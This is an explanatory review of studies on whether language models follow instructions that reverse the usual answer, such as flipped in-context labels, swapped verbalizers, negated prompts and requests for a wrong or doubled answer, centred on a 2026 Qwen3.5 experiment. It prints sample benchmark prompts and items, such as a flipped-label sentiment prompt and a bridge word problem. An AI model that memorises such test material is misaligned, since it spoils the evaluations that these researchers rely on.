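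This is weaker evidence against instruction following than it seems, because the labels in the examples always answered the entailment question. A person paid for correct answers would also have learned to disregard the question about sports. The results without examples are stronger evidence. T0++, an 11-billion-parameter version of T0 trained on extra datasets, did better on average with proper prompts. But it scored 78% when the prompt asked whether the first sentence was grammatical, the same as with one of the proper prompts. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered that question would have said yes every time and scored only 52.7%.

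Webson and Pavlick also changed the words the models had to answer with. After 32 examples, the 235-million-parameter model's median accuracy was 22.2 percentage points lower when "no" stood for entailment and "yes" for its absence. A misleading prompt with ordinary yes/no answers often worked better than a proper prompt with "cat" and "dog" as the answers. The meaning of the answer words mattered more than the prompt, which suggests reversed labels are a harder test than a misleading prompt.

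### Examples with flipped labels

A language model can pick up a task from worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, used it to test whether models would adopt a reversed rule. They gave each model 16 examples per label and flipped some or all of the labels. Here is a complete prompt in their format, shortened to four examples, with every label flipped:

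```
Input: a pale imitation
Output: Positive Sentiment
Input: with purpose and finesse
Output: Negative Sentiment
Input: falls flat as a spoof.
Output: Positive Sentiment
Input: so larger than life
Output: Negative Sentiment
Input: the sheer joy and pride
Output:
```

The prompt contains no instruction. A model that follows the examples outputs "Negative Sentiment", and one that uses the labels' usual meanings outputs "Positive Sentiment". The researchers marked the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the reversed labels perfectly would score 0%. The table shows average results over several two-label tasks when every example had the wrong label.

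| Models | Accuracy against the true labels |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350M to 175B | about the level of guessing (50%) |
| PaLM, 8B to 540B | as low as 31% |
| Flan-PaLM, 8B to 540B | never below guessing |
| text-davinci-002, from the InstructGPT series, size not public | 22.5% |

With correct labels, text-davinci-002 scored 90.3%, so the flipped examples changed most of its answers. The accuracy of smaller models stayed fairly flat as the researchers flipped more labels. They concluded that only large models can override the usual meaning of a label. However, they counted even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 as small because it behaved like the smaller models, so the conclusion is partly a matter of definition. There was also one task, sorting sentences about films into subjective and objective, where models of every size tended to follow the flipped labels. The researchers couldn't explain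 this, though models may have a weaker tendency to use those labels in the usual way.

Some models could learn a new labelling rule from examples, but not one that contradicted the labels' usual meanings. When the researchers replaced the sentiment labels with "Foo" and "Bar", a mid-sized InstructGPT model, text-curie-001, classified 94% of film reviews correctly. When they swapped "positive" and "negative" instead, its accuracy under the new rule was 74 percentage points lower. Both prompts required the model to learn which label went with which kind of review, so most of the difference must have come from the meanings it already associated with "positive" and "negative".

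The smallest InstructGPT model, text-ada-001, also scored 80% with "Foo" and "Bar" as labels. But its accuracy fell to 54% when the test reviews came from a different collection, while text-curie-001 still scored 90%. So the smallest model didn't apply the rule reliably even when the labels had no usual meaning to override.

### Before and after instruction tuning

Flan-PaLM is PaLM with instruction tuning, so the two can be compared directly. With "Foo" and "Bar" as labels, the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM scored 9.6 points higher than PaLM of the same size. The difference varied widely between tasks. Flan-PaLM scored 28 points higher on film reviews but 23 points lower on telling subjective sentences from objective ones. With flipped labels, Flan-PaLM gave the true labels more often than PaLM did at every size. Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that tuning improved the models' ability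 to learn new labels but strengthened their reliance on the labels' usual meaning even more.

This fits the toy case from the section on training. Flan's collection consists largely of public datasets with their ordinary labels, so the share of unusual requests would be close to zero. Other kinds of tuning may have a different effect. Text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also tuned to follow instructions, adopted the flipped labels more readily than any PaLM model. But the researchers didn't know which base model it came from, so they couldn't compare it with an untuned version. They later proposed symbol tuning, which trains models on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels.

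### Why larger models react more to wrong labels

The flipped prompt is ambiguous because its labels might express a rule that the user wants, or they might be mistakes. If they are mistakes, a model that outputs "Positive Sentiment" for "the sheer joy and pride" is right. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, offer a theory in which small models resist flipped labels for the same reason that they are robust to noise.

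In one of their two simplified settings, a small attention network has to predict a number for a new input from M examples in its prompt. Each input has several independent features, and feature j has variance λ_j. The size of the network, r, is the number of features it can use. Shi and colleagues prove that the best network of size r uses the r features with the largest variance and ignores the rest. Its prediction for a new input q is

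ŷ = Σ_{j ≤ r} v_j · [ (1/M) Σ_i y_i x_{i,j} ] · q_j, with v_j = N / ( (N + 1) λ_j + Σ_k λ_k )

Here x_{i,j} is feature j of example i, y_i is its label, and N is the number of examples in each training prompt. The term in square brackets measures how closely the labels vary with feature j.

Suppose each label now contains a random error with variance σ². From the formula, these errors add to the prediction a noise term with variance

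(σ² / M) Σ_{j ≤ r} (v_j λ_j)²

If N is large, each v_j λ_j is close to 1, and the variance is about σ²r / M. A network that uses ten times as many features therefore picks up about ten times as much noise. It can also use real information in features that a smaller network ignores, so it does better when the labels are clean and there are enough examples. Shi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their other setting, where size is the number of attention heads, and report that tests on Llama models fit the theory.

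The regression setting explains scattered errors better than a complete reversal. If every y_i changes sign, then ŷ changes sign too, whatever r is, so the smallest network would follow the reversal as closely as the largest. Real language models did not behave this way. They have seen the word "positive" in many favourable reviews, whereas the network in this setting has no learned association between a label and its meaning. The theory is therefore a good reason not to treat all resistance to changed labels as a defect, but it leaves out the learned associations that the experiments were meant to test.

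### Stating the reversal as an instruction

Stating the rule is one way to remove the ambiguity. In *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) told models which word to output for each class and gave no examples. A verbalizer is the mapping from classes to output words. For film reviews, a natural instruction assigns "positive" to favourable reviews and "negative" to unfavourable ones. A neutral instruction uses unrelated words such as "lake" and "river", and an unnatural one swaps the natural words. The researchers also used "1" and "0", and "yes" and "no", in both the usual and reversed order. They tested nine two-class datasets covering sentiment, entailment, paraphrase and subjectivity, with 100 items from each.

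With natural and neutral instructions, larger models generally did better. Models of up to 30 billion parameters lost accuracy when the words were neutral, although nothing about the words contradicted the usual answer. With reversed instructions, there was no common trend:

| Family | Sizes | Effect of size on accuracy with reversed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 80M to 11B | fell, then rose, but stayed well below chance |
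| OPT-IML | 1.3B and 30B | fell, and was well below chance |
| Vicuna | 7B and 13B | rose overall, but fell when the label names were swapped |
| OpenAI's models | mostly not public | rose, but GPT-4 was still 15.7 points below its score with natural instructions |

OPT-IML and Vicuna had only two sizes each, so their trends could easily be due to something other than size. The low scores of Flan-T5 and OPT-IML are more informative, because a model that couldn't do the tasks would score about 50%. Scores below that suggest the models were often identifying the right class and then giving its usual label despite the instruction.

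Performance also depended on which labels were reversed. In every family, the largest model was best at reversing 1 and 0, worse at reversing yes and no, and worst at swapping the label names themselves. Most models still did worse with reversed digits than with ordinary ones.

When Li and colleagues swapped the label names, ChatGPT and GPT-4 averaged close to 50% accuracy, but not by guessing. Both followed the reversed instruction almost perfectly on film reviews, where ChatGPT did 1 point better than with the natural labels and GPT-4 did 5 points worse. They almost never followed it on SICK, an entailment dataset, where their accuracy fell by 96 and 99 points. The researchers suggest that entailment requires more reasoning, which makes it harder to also apply the reversal.

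Asking the models to think step by step helped ChatGPT and GPT-4 considerably on entailment but made ChatGPT worse on sentiment. The largest Flan-T5, Vicuna and OPT-IML models still scored below chance. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the method to models that also accept images.

### Inferring a rule and obeying one

Flipped examples require the model to notice a pattern, treat it as intended, and apply it, while reversed instructions state the rule, so the model only has to apply it. Li and colleagues tested later versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 with both, adding four correctly reversed examples to the instruction. The table gives average accuracy over the nine datasets.

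| Model | Usual labels, instruction only | Swapped labels, instruction only | Swapped labels, instruction and four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81.8 | 52.1 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4 | 89.4 | 58.4 | 88.4 |

When given examples, GPT-4 nearly matched its ordinary score, so it could perform the reversed tasks even though it often failed to do so from the instruction alone. The examples barely helped ChatGPT. Testing with only one kind of prompt would not have shown this difference.

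Flan-PaLM followed flipped examples less than PaLM did, but it might still have followed a plain instruction to swap the labels. Li and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so their results can't show whether tuning made such an instruction easier or harder to follow.

### Larger models that did worse

Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, tested models on explicit instructions both before and after tuning. They changed each prompt in nine datasets to ask for a wrong answer, such as an inappropriate ending to a sentence. The models chose between a right option and one or more wrong ones. As GPT-3 grew from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, it did better with the original prompts and worse with the negated ones. OPT, a family of base models from 125 million parameters up, showed the same pattern.

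The average of the two scores stayed near 50%, as expected if the models treated both prompts alike. If a model picks the right answer with probability a and ignores the negation, it scores a on the original prompt and 1 − a on the negated one. The average is always 50%, and any increase in a lowers the negated score by the same amount. The larger models scored lower on the negated prompts, which asked for wrong answers, because they were better at the underlying task.

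Instruction tuning helped only a little. Larger versions of T0 and InstructGPT also did worse on negated prompts than smaller ones. Jang and colleagues then trained OPT models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters on negated prompts. This raised their scores on those prompts but lowered them on the original ones, so the average across both was still about 50%. Every training prompt called for a wrong answer, so the models didn't need to read the instruction to know whether to give a right or wrong one. Three 13-year-olds who took a sample of the same tests averaged 31.3 points higher than the best model.

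The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest held in 2022, collected more tasks on which larger models did worse. It received 99 submissions and awarded prizes to 11. Most of the models tested were base models. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes four likely causes. One is a strong prior, where a model relies more on what it learned in pretraining than on the prompt. Another is a distractor task, where the model does an easier task instead of the one requested.

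In one winning task, Resisting Correction, the model must repeat a sentence exactly, including any mistakes. One sentence contains "prios", a misspelling of "priors". Small models usually copied the misspelling, while larger ones corrected it more often. Another task redefines π as 462 and includes a question that depends on the new value. Human raters agreed with the intended answers on every sampled item from both tasks, so the instructions were understandable.

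Some of these trends reversed in larger models. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the 11 tasks on PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Accuracy fell and then rose on six tasks, fell throughout on four, and rose throughout on one. Even where accuracy rose again, the largest model was often no better than the smallest.

Putting one worked example in the prompt removed the steady decline on the remaining four tasks. When the example also included written reasoning, models with at least 8 billion parameters improved on almost all the tasks. The 1-billion-parameter model did worse on several of them, probably because it couldn't reason well enough in writing to benefit.

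### How the task decides the direction

*Beyond Positive Scaling* (2023) helps explain these trends by splitting a negated question into two parts, answering the original question and understanding the negation. For a question with two options, suppose a model identifies the ordinary answer with probability a and, independently, applies the negation with probability n. It is correct if it does both, or if it does neither and the two errors cancel out:

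accuracy = a·n + (1 − a)(1 − n) = ½ + 2(a − ½)(n − ½)

A small model that can't answer the question has a = 0.5 and scores 50% whatever n is. A medium-sized model with a = 0.8 and n = 0.1 scores 26%, and a large one with a = 0.95 and n = 0.9 scores 86%. These numbers are invented, but they show how accuracy can fall and then rise even though both abilities are better in the largest model. Researchers see only the fall if they test no models large enough for n to start rising, and they may see only the rise if n rises early.

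The same formula applies to swapped labels, and n can vary between tasks as well as models. ChatGPT had an n close to 1 on film reviews and close to 0 on SICK. A score near 50% is therefore hard to interpret, because the model may be unable to do the task, may follow the instruction half the time, or may follow it only on some datasets, so the Qwen3.5 study by Farajidizaji and Raina counts only items that the model first answers correctly under the ordinary instruction.

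Resisting Correction doesn't fit the formula, because copying a misspelling requires no knowledge that a small model lacks. The tendency to correct the word grows with model size, so a small model can succeed because its tendency is weaker. With swapped sentiment labels, even a fairly small model already tends to give the usual label, and it must both classify the review and reverse the result. A small model's success at copying errors is therefore a poor guide to whether it will give the opposite label when asked.

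## Asking the same model for the right answer and then for a different one

In the Qwen3.5 study, published in July 2026, Farajidizaji and Raina tested the opposite-label request and two others like it. They paired every item with a standard instruction asking for the usual answer and a non-standard one asking for an answer that differs from it in a specified way. These prompts state the rule in words, unlike the flipped examples. The five models have 0.8, 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, so all but the largest are small.

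### One item, two instructions

The experiment covered three tasks, with three datasets for each:

| Task | Standard request | Non-standard request | Datasets and number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, four options | the correct option | an incorrect option | RACE-Middle (1,436), ARC-Challenge (1,165), OpenBookQA (500) |
| Sentiment | the true sentiment | the opposite sentiment | Multi-class Sentiment (3,276), Rotten Tomatoes (1,066), FinancialPhraseBank (197) |
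| Arithmetic word problems | the answer | twice the answer | MAWPS (355), Calc-asdiv-a (1,218), MultiArith (180) |

RACE-Middle contains reading-comprehension questions from middle-school English exams. The other two multiple-choice sets contain science questions without a passage. The sentiment texts are informal posts and comments, snippets of film reviews, and sentences from financial news. The researchers dropped neutral texts because neutral sentiment has no opposite.

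Every prompt consists of an instruction, the item, a reminder of the output format and the cue "Answer:". Only the opening instruction changes, and the researchers wrote three wordings of each instruction. For sentiment, one wording is to classify the text and return the opposite sentiment, and another is to determine the correct sentiment first and then output the opposite label. The main results are averages over the three wordings.

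For multiple choice and sentiment, software picked the highest-scoring first token among the four letters or the two labels, instead of having the models write a full response. For the maths problems, the model wrote a response and the software took the last number in it as the answer.

The researchers always marked answers against the original answer key, so under the non-standard instruction a match with the key normally means failure. Their main measure, the Instruction-Following Failure Rate (IFFR), counts only the items that the model got right under the standard instruction:

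IFFR = (items that match the key under both instructions) / (items that match the key under the standard instruction)

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. When asked for a different answer, it repeats the correct one on 60 of those 80. Its IFFR is 60/80, or 75%. The 20 questions it got wrong don't count.

Leaving out the texts a model first got wrong matters most for models that usually follow the instruction. If a model misclassifies a review and then reverses its answer, it has followed the instruction, but its new answer matches the key. On Multi-class Sentiment, the 27-billion-parameter model classified 90.2% of the texts correctly. If it had always reversed its answer, it would have matched the key on the other 9.8%. It matched on 10.0%, which looks like a 10% failure rate, but its IFFR was only 2.7%.

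### Results by model size

The first table shows each model's accuracy under the standard instruction, in percent.

| Dataset | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-Middle | 70.15 | 81.11 | 90.62 | 92.76 | 95.01 |
| ARC-Challenge | 64.95 | 80.29 | 91.73 | 94.54 | 97.51 |
| OpenBookQA | 57.47 | 72.60 | 86.07 | 91.87 | 96.87 |
| Multi-class Sentiment | 88.08 | 89.80 | 90.03 | 89.34 | 90.24 |
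| Rotten Tomatoes | 82.46 | 84.55 | 89.09 | 90.43 | 92.03 |
| FinancialPhraseBank | 93.40 | 96.78 | 94.75 | 93.91 | 99.49 |
| MAWPS | 27.04 | 39.81 | 71.27 | 80.66 | 93.61 |
| Calc-asdiv-a | 35.36 | 55.31 | 88.51 | 80.05 | 97.10 |
| MultiArith | 8.70 | 5.93 | 48.33 | 78.33 | 97.04 |

The second shows the IFFR, where a lower figure means that the model less often repeated the usual answer.

| Dataset | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
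|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-Middle | 95.72 | 97.97 | 80.74 | 25.09 | 4.15 |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.75 | 92.06 | 36.06 | 20.06 | 0.53 |
| OpenBookQA | 70.63 | 83.64 | 30.80 | 15.73 | 1.38 |
| Multi-class Sentiment | 95.71 | 89.80 | 29.45 | 20.04 | 2.74 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 93.57 | 84.14 | 36.83 | 49.92 | 8.63 |
| FinancialPhraseBank | 97.67 | 94.06 | 32.54 | 57.29 | 2.38 |
| MAWPS | 60.83 | 24.21 | 25.23 | 4.19 | 5.61 |
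| Calc-asdiv-a | 60.14 | 24.18 | 29.73 | 6.31 | 1.41 |
| MultiArith | 60.69 | 21.51 | 19.91 | 5.19 | 17.73 |

On Multi-class Sentiment, standard accuracy changes only from 88% to 90% with model size, so better classification can hardly explain the steep fall in the IFFR. On all three sentiment datasets, asking the smallest model for the opposite label had almost no visible effect. It gave the true label about one percentage point *more* often than when asked for the truth.

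The multiple-choice results also differ greatly between the smallest and largest models, but the larger models are much better at that task too. The maths results are harder to interpret.

### Exceptions to the trend

On multiple-choice questions, the 2-billion-parameter model repeated the correct answer more often than the 0.8-billion-parameter model on all three datasets. Guessing may account for part of the difference, so the larger model is not necessarily worse at following instructions.

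Suppose a model knows some of the answers and guesses the others at random among four options. It makes one lucky guess for every three wrong ones, so if its accuracy is a, lucky guesses make up (1 − a) / 3a of its correct answers. Now suppose that it ignores the instruction completely but guesses afresh whenever the prompt changes. It repeats every answer it knows and a quarter of its lucky guesses, which gives

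IFFR = 1 − (1 − a) / 4a

On OpenBookQA, this formula gives about 81% for the smallest model and 91% for the next one, while the measured values were 71% and 84%. Two models that ignored the instruction equally could differ by nine points because one can answer more questions without guessing. The measured difference was 13 points. The formula doesn't fit RACE-Middle, where it gives the smallest model 89%, below the measured 96%, so the model must have repeated most of its lucky guesses there.

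RACE-Middle also stands out at 4 billion parameters, where the IFFR was 81%, compared with 36% and 31% on the science questions. In these prompts a whole passage separates the instruction from the answer, so the instruction may have less influence by the end. The RACE-Middle wordings also differ slightly, and the researchers didn't test the effect of distance, which they could do by moving the instruction to the end of the prompt.

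On two of the sentiment datasets, the 9-billion-parameter model did worse than the 4-billion-parameter one. Results also varied widely between wordings of the request. On FinancialPhraseBank, the 9-billion-parameter model's mean IFFR was 57.29%, with a standard deviation of 47.46 points across the three wordings. Three numbers between 0 and 100 can have that mean and spread only if one is about 6 or lower and another is about 85 or higher. So the model obeyed one wording almost every time, or close to it, and ignored another about as consistently.

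Farajidizaji and Raina note that wording mattered most at 4 and 9 billion parameters. In sentiment classification, it mattered much less for the smallest and largest models, which both had standard deviations below 6 points. The contrast between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters therefore doesn't depend on a particular choice of words, though the order of the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models might.

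For sentiment and maths, the researchers ran the smaller models themselves in Google Colab but used a commercial service, DeepInfra, for the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models. They did not control the numerical precision DeepInfra used, which might have contributed to some of the odd results at 9 billion parameters. But the change of service can't explain the main trend, because all the multiple-choice runs used DeepInfra, and the steepest fall in the sentiment IFFR came between the 2- and 4-billion-parameter models, both of which ran in Colab.

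### The maths results

In their discussion, Farajidizaji and Raina write that for the 0.8- and 2-billion-parameter models, non-standard accuracy and IFFR "approach 100%". That is roughly true for sentiment and RACE-Middle but wrong for maths, where the smallest model's IFFR was about 60% on all three datasets and the 2-billion-parameter model's was between 21% and 24%.

Some of these figures rest on very few problems. The smallest model solved 8.7% of the 180 MultiArith problems, or about 16, so each of those changes the IFFR by around six points. The 2-billion-parameter model solved about 11. Neither model solves these problems reliably, so their results are a poor test of whether a competent model ignores instructions.

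The smallest model also gave more correct answers to MultiArith when told to double them. It got about 16 right when asked for the answer, and gave the correct but undoubled answer to about 27 when asked for twice the answer. Most of those 27 were problems it had got wrong under the standard instruction, and the IFFR leaves them out. Perhaps the non-standard wordings, which talk about solving the problem or finding the correct answer, made the model more careful. If so, the instruction did influence the model, but not in the way it was meant to.

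At the other end of the range, the 27-billion-parameter model solved 97% of the MultiArith problems but had an IFFR of 18%, up from 5% at 9 billion parameters. It solved about 175 problems, so the increase is too large to attribute to a few unlucky items. The researchers suggest that the model sometimes reverts to the familiar objective.

The scoring method could also explain the result. The software takes the last number in the response, so if a model answered "2 × 12" without working it out, it would record 12 and count a failure. Reading the responses would show whether this happened.

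A single wording can lower a model's score a great deal even when no conflict is involved. On Calc-asdiv-a, the 9-billion-parameter model averaged 80% across the standard wordings, with a standard deviation of 21 points, so at least one ordinary request for the correct answer must have brought its accuracy below 60%.

### What a low failure rate means

An IFFR of 0% would mean that the model always changed its answer when asked, and 100% that it never did. Values in between should be compared with chance. A program that picked options at random would have an IFFR of 25% on multiple choice, because it would pick the correct one of four options a quarter of the time, and 50% on sentiment, which has two options.

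The smallest model's IFFR of 96% on sentiment is far above the 50% expected by chance, so it was clearly choosing the true label rather than answering at random. The largest model's IFFR of 0.5% on ARC-Challenge is far below the 25% expected by chance, so it must have identified the correct option to avoid it that reliably.

The 9-billion-parameter model's score on RACE-Middle fell from 81% to 25.09%, almost exactly what random choice would give. The model may have followed the instruction on three-quarters of the questions. Or the instruction may have disrupted it so that its choice had little to do with the question, for example because it kept choosing the same letter. The published averages fit both explanations. Shuffling the options and checking whether the model still avoided the same answer would help to separate them.

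The same model's 49.92% on Rotten Tomatoes also matches chance, but here the model was probably not choosing at random. Random choices would have scored close to 50% with each wording, whereas the model's scores had a standard deviation of 37 points across wordings, so the highest and lowest were at least 60 points apart.

In maths, a low IFFR is even weaker evidence that a model followed the instruction, because any number other than the original answer counts as a success. If the original answer is 12 and the model is asked to double it, the correct output is 24, but 23 or 7 would also count. A weak model's answers may change whenever the prompt changes, so the 2-billion-parameter model, which solved only 40% of the MAWPS problems, might have reached an IFFR of 24% while doubling few answers correctly.

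It would be simple and useful to also mark the responses against twice the correct answer, and to count how often a model that solves a problem under one standard wording also solves it under another. If the 2-billion-parameter model repeated its correct answers only 50% of the time when only the phrasing changed, then ignoring the request to double the answer would give it an IFFR of 50%, not 100%.

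*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) shows that a model can choose the right task and still get the answer wrong. The researchers gave models two conflicting tasks, one of which had priority, and accepted only responses that matched the complete output of the priority task. Before any special training, Qwen3.5-9B managed this on 19.8% of the prompts. Among the responses that matched neither task, the largest group for eight of nine models was those that stated the correct choice of task but got the answer wrong. In the doubling experiment, such a mistake would count as following the instruction.

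### First tokens and written answers

Reading only the first token means the software never has to interpret a rambling reply, but the chosen label may not be what the model would have written. Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 90% as its first token, "positive" 3% and "negative" 2%. The software records "positive", although the model would almost certainly have begun a sentence that might have ended with either label.

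*My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token scores with written answers on multiple-choice questions and concluded that the scores heavily misrepresent what instruction-tuned models write, especially on sensitive topics, where the models often refuse. The scores were also more sensitive to the prompt's format. The mismatch is probably smaller in Farajidizaji and Raina's experiment, because models seldom refuse questions about school science or film reviews, and the researchers told them to return a single letter or word.

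Written answers can be ambiguous too, but few were in *Look at the Text* (2024). Two annotators read 800 answers by Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that only 16 (2%) contradicted themselves, for example by choosing option A and then describing option B. Scoring the written answers would therefore have been feasible.

First-token scoring may be unfair to one wording, which tells the model to determine the correct sentiment first and then output the opposite label. The model might begin with "positive" and continue with "so the opposite is negative". This answer breaks the one-word rule but does reverse the sentiment, and first-token scoring would count it as a complete failure.

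### Solving and changing the answer in one step

Qwen3.5 has a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Farajidizaji and Raina switched it off for every model. With first-token scoring, a model therefore had to work out the sentiment of a text and reverse it in a single pass through the network, without writing down the first result. For the maths prompts, they allowed more tokens but told the model not to explain.

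A small model may be able to do each step separately but still fail to do both at once. Some evidence for this comes from maths problems in which each question depends on the answer to the previous one. According to The Decoder's *Study reveals major reasoning flaws in smaller AI language models*, smaller models had a larger gap in performance between single and chained problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-IT, a specialised model, solved over 80% of a set of difficult high-school competition problems but under 60% of chained problems at primary-school level.

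This explanation is less convincing for multiple choice. Three of the four options are incorrect, so a model could comply most of the time without solving the question. Always choosing A would give an IFFR of around 25% if the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. The two smallest models chose the correct option on over 95% of the RACE-Middle questions they could answer. They may have been unable to use the instruction in a single pass, but they can't have failed because an incorrect option was hard to find.

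A result from *Inverse IFEval* suggests that reasoning might have helped. One of its tasks gives the model a list of easy questions and requires it to get a certain number of them wrong. On the English version, the Thinking version of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 57.35 and the Instruct version, which answers directly, scored 14.34. On the Chinese version, the scores were 93.19 and 6.45. However, the two models were trained separately, which could account for some of the gap. They also have 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for each token, so the result may not carry over to a model with 0.8 billion parameters.

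Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, avoided the first problem by switching the reasoning mode on and off in the same Qwen3 models. On IFEval, reasoning slightly *lowered* the share of prompts on which a model met every constraint:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Fail to pass | Pass to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.5% | 59.0% | 8.3% | 11.8% |
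| Qwen3-4B | 73.0% | 70.6% | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.1% | 73.8% | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.5% | 76.0% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.2% | 73.9% | 4.6% | 6.8% |

The last two columns show that the small net losses come from many changes in both directions. Reasoning tended to help with constraints that require counting or planning across the whole response, and to hurt with those that depend on exact details, such as a ban on commas. Senthil Kumar drew up these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the split may look neater than it would have if the groups had been set in advance. But the same split appeared in four models from Tencent's Hunyuan family, even though reasoning raised the overall scores of three and left the fourth's unchanged.

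Much of the harm came from the length of the answers. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss on exact details shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. A one-word sentiment label leaves little room for this kind of error. Reversing a label also requires an intermediate result, which written reasoning provides. So the losses on IFEval are weak evidence that reasoning would fail to help with opposite labels. But they show that a developer can't assume written reasoning improves instruction following in general. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models and found significant losses from written reasoning.

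The obvious experiment is to repeat the Qwen3.5 comparison with reasoning on. If the smallest model's IFFR on sentiment fell from 96% to 10%, it would be hard to argue that the model doesn't understand the request. If the IFFR stayed high while the model correctly wrote down both the sentiment and the instruction to reverse it, habit would be the better explanation. A high IFFR alone wouldn't be enough to point to habit, because a very small model may reason too badly for the extra steps to help, as happened with the 1-billion-parameter PaLM on several inverse scaling tasks.

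### What the study can say about tuning

Farajidizaji and Raina introduce their experiment as a question about instruction tuning, but all five of their models are instruction-tuned. A high IFFR could reflect a habit from pretraining that tuning failed to remove, or one that tuning created or strengthened, as seems to have happened when Flan-PaLM followed flipped labels less than PaLM did. To tell which, researchers would need to run the same test on the base models.

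This comparison would be fairly easy to do. *Qwen3.5-4B-Base Dataset Evaluation*, a page on Hugging Face, describes a 4-billion-parameter base model released in March 2026. First-token scoring suits a base model well because it doesn't matter whether the model would go on to write a proper answer. The prompts also end in "Answer:", which a text predictor can continue naturally. Since pretraining may already include instruction data, the comparison would measure only the effect of the developer's later training.

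*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on a related behaviour. It measured how often their answers went along with beliefs stated in the prompt that contradicted what the models had learned. Most base models did so at least as often as their tuned versions. In the exception, Qwen3-8B, the tuned version agreed with the stated belief 18.1% more than the base model. Going along with someone's belief isn't the same as obeying an instruction, and a model that resists a false belief may be behaving well. Still, the direction of tuning's effect differed between models, so it would be risky to guess what it was for Qwen3.5.

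Farajidizaji and Raina chose the Qwen3.5 family because its models share an architecture and, they write, a training recipe after pretraining, which would leave size as the main difference. In the previous generation, however, the recipe depended on size, since the smaller Qwen3 models learned from the larger ones. If the same is true of Qwen3.5, differences in training could explain some of the contrast between its small models and the 27-billion-parameter one.

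As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a reply to the study or a replication on another model family. Related work makes the general trend more believable. *KCIF* (Murthy et al., 2024), which let models reason before answering, also found that performance drops more in a family's smaller models when an instruction alters the usual answer. *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025) tests a similar ability by asking models to play people who are worse at maths. Neither paper provides the missing base-model figures for Qwen3.5. Researchers would need those figures at every size to find out whether tuning weakened the habit in the larger models or strengthened it in the smaller ones.

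## Tests of unusual answer formats and forbidden habits

In the Qwen3.5 experiment, the models answered without writing out any reasoning, and on the maths problems any number other than the original answer counted as a success. The KCIF benchmark mentioned above, from Murthy, Kumar and colleagues' *Evaluating the Instruction-following Abilities of Language Models using Knowledge Tasks* (2024), had already avoided both weaknesses. A model has to answer a question, make a simple change to the answer, and give the exact result, and the prompts tell it to think step by step first.

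### One question and several correct outputs

The researchers took about 7,900 questions from five public datasets and combined them with 13 types of instruction. In one question, a man walking at 5 km/h crosses a bridge in 15 minutes, and the model has to find the bridge's length in metres. He covers a quarter of 5 km, so the answer is 1,250 metres, option d.

The correct output under the ordinary instruction is the label, "d". Other instructions require the text of the option, "1250", the number with two decimal places, "1250.00", or the number plus one, "1251". When the answer is a word such as "desks", the model may have to reverse it ("sksed") or alternate its capitals ("DeSkS").

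Software can classify about 80% of the errors by comparing the output with a list of likely mistakes. Suppose the correct option is 1250 and the model is told to add one, so the correct output is 1251. An output of 1250 is an instruction error, because the model found the right option but didn't add one. An output of 1001 is a knowledge error, because the model added one to the wrong option, 1000. An output of 1000 counts as both. Murthy and colleagues suspect that many of the unclassified errors are more severe failures to follow the instruction. On text changes, nearly 48% of all outputs from Llama-3.2-1B contained errors the software couldn't classify.

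The instructions themselves were clear enough. Two computer scientists followed 75 of them by hand, and got 98.7% and 94.7% right.

### Drops by model size

The table compares each model's score for printing the correct label with its average score across five categories of change. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Correct label | Average loss after a change | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.10 | 0.08 | 87.6% |
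| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.47 | 0.38 | 81.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.40 | 67.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.79 | 0.41 | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.36 | 0.33 | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.44 | 0.31 | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.31 | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.81 | 0.30 | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.29 | 36.2% |

Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-72B lost about the same amount in absolute terms, but the relative drop is more useful here. If a model makes the change correctly with probability f, whether or not it has chosen the right option, its score falls from a to a·f, a relative drop of 1 − f. By this estimate, Qwen2.5-72B makes the change correctly about 63% of the time and Qwen2.5-3B about 30%.

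The 87.6% for Llama-3.2-1B is weak evidence of whether it follows instructions. Three of the five datasets have two options per question, so picking labels at random would score about 0.34. The model scored 0.10, so it usually failed to give a usable answer even when the instruction required no change.

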